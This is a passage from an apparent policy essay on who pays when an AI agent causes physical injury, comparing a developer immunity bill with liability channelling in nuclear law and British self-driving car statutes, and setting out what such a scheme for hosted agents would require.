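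The misuse argument does little to protect Anthropic in the clinic case, because the deployer made an ordinary request and the model carried it out in a harmful way. A law can protect developers from liability for their users' crimes and still hold them liable for harm their models cause while carrying out innocent requests.

A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis takes a middle course by offering developers conditional immunity. According to PYMNTS, they would get it only when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products, and only if they publish a model card and key design specifications. A doctor can reject an AI's suggested diagnosis, and good documentation helps the doctor judge when to do so. That reasoning fails for an agent that acts before any professional has seen what it proposes. The deployer in the clinic case isn't a licensed professional, so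 Anthropic would get no immunity for harm from his use.

### Naming one payer

Under all these proposals, the patient must work out whom to sue. A legislature could spare her that with *channelling*, a rule that makes one party pay the victim and leaves that party to recover from others later, if at all.

Nuclear law fixes the division of liability most strictly. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without fault and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims generally can't sue the company that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve. The operator can recover from a supplier only if a written contract allows it, but can also recover from an individual who intended the damage. The United States gets a similar result from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the operator's financial protection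 also covers anyone else a court holds liable.

Reactor makers wanted this protection because one accident could have bankrupted them. But it also lets a careless supplier pay nothing. Nuclear regulators partly make up for that by inspecting designs and equipment, but nobody inspects agent frameworks before people download them.

Britain took a milder approach to self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorising them and makes a named company answerable for how each one drives. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims keep their ordinary claims against other people.

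The 2018 Act also deals with an owner who tampers with the car's software or fails to install a safety-critical update. The insurer can refuse to pay for that owner's injuries, but it must still pay an injured stranger, and it can sometimes recover the money from the owner. A similar rule for agents would resolve the dispute over disabled approval prompts without involving the patient.

### What channelling would require of agents

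Suppose Congress made the hosted model provider the first payer for physical injuries that an agent causes by acting on someone else's system. Anthropic would pay the patient $1,000,000. Under the earlier shares, it could recover $300,000 from the deployer and nothing from the penniless builder, so it would bear $700,000, the same as under joint and several liability. But the patient would have to prove only that an agent running on Claude cancelled her appointment and that the delay harmed her.

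For this to work, victims must be able to trace an agent. A car can be traced by its number plate, but the clinic's log contains only a patient's login. Outside services would need a reliable way to record that a command came from an agent and which provider's model the agent used. Otherwise, the patient would need the deployer's transcript to find out who the first payer was.

The liable party must also be able to pay, and victims need a fallback when it can't. British motorists must carry insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, compensates people injured by uninsured drivers. AI agents have no equivalent scheme, and some insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies.

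The event that triggers payment has to be easy to recognise. Under British law, the test is whether an authorised car was driving itself. An agent's independence is harder to define, particularly if the deployer clicked "approve" on a line of code he didn't understand. Limiting the scheme to physical injury would exclude most small disputes, including the one over the gym waitlist.

Channelling also requires working recourse, or whoever was careless avoids paying for the harm. Anthropic would need logs that show what the framework did, but OpenClaw's audit ledger leaves out the commands. It would also need a builder who can pay. When the builder can't, Anthropic's practical remedy is to refuse service to frameworks that lack an approval prompt, which produced the lowest total cost in the earlier example with a poor builder. The invented injury rate used earlier suggests Anthropic would have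 a strong motive to do this. At one injury per 100,000 booking tasks, awards of $1,000,000 would average $10 per task before any recourse, which is probably more than a provider earns from the task. A prompt would halve that average.

Hosted agents could plausibly meet these conditions within a few years, since providers already have accounts, records and money. Agents running on downloaded weights could not, because no provider handles their requests, and a law requiring every private user to buy insurance would be nearly impossible to enforce on a program running at home. A scheme that covered only hosted models would make them more expensive, and some deployers would switch to uninsured downloaded ones.
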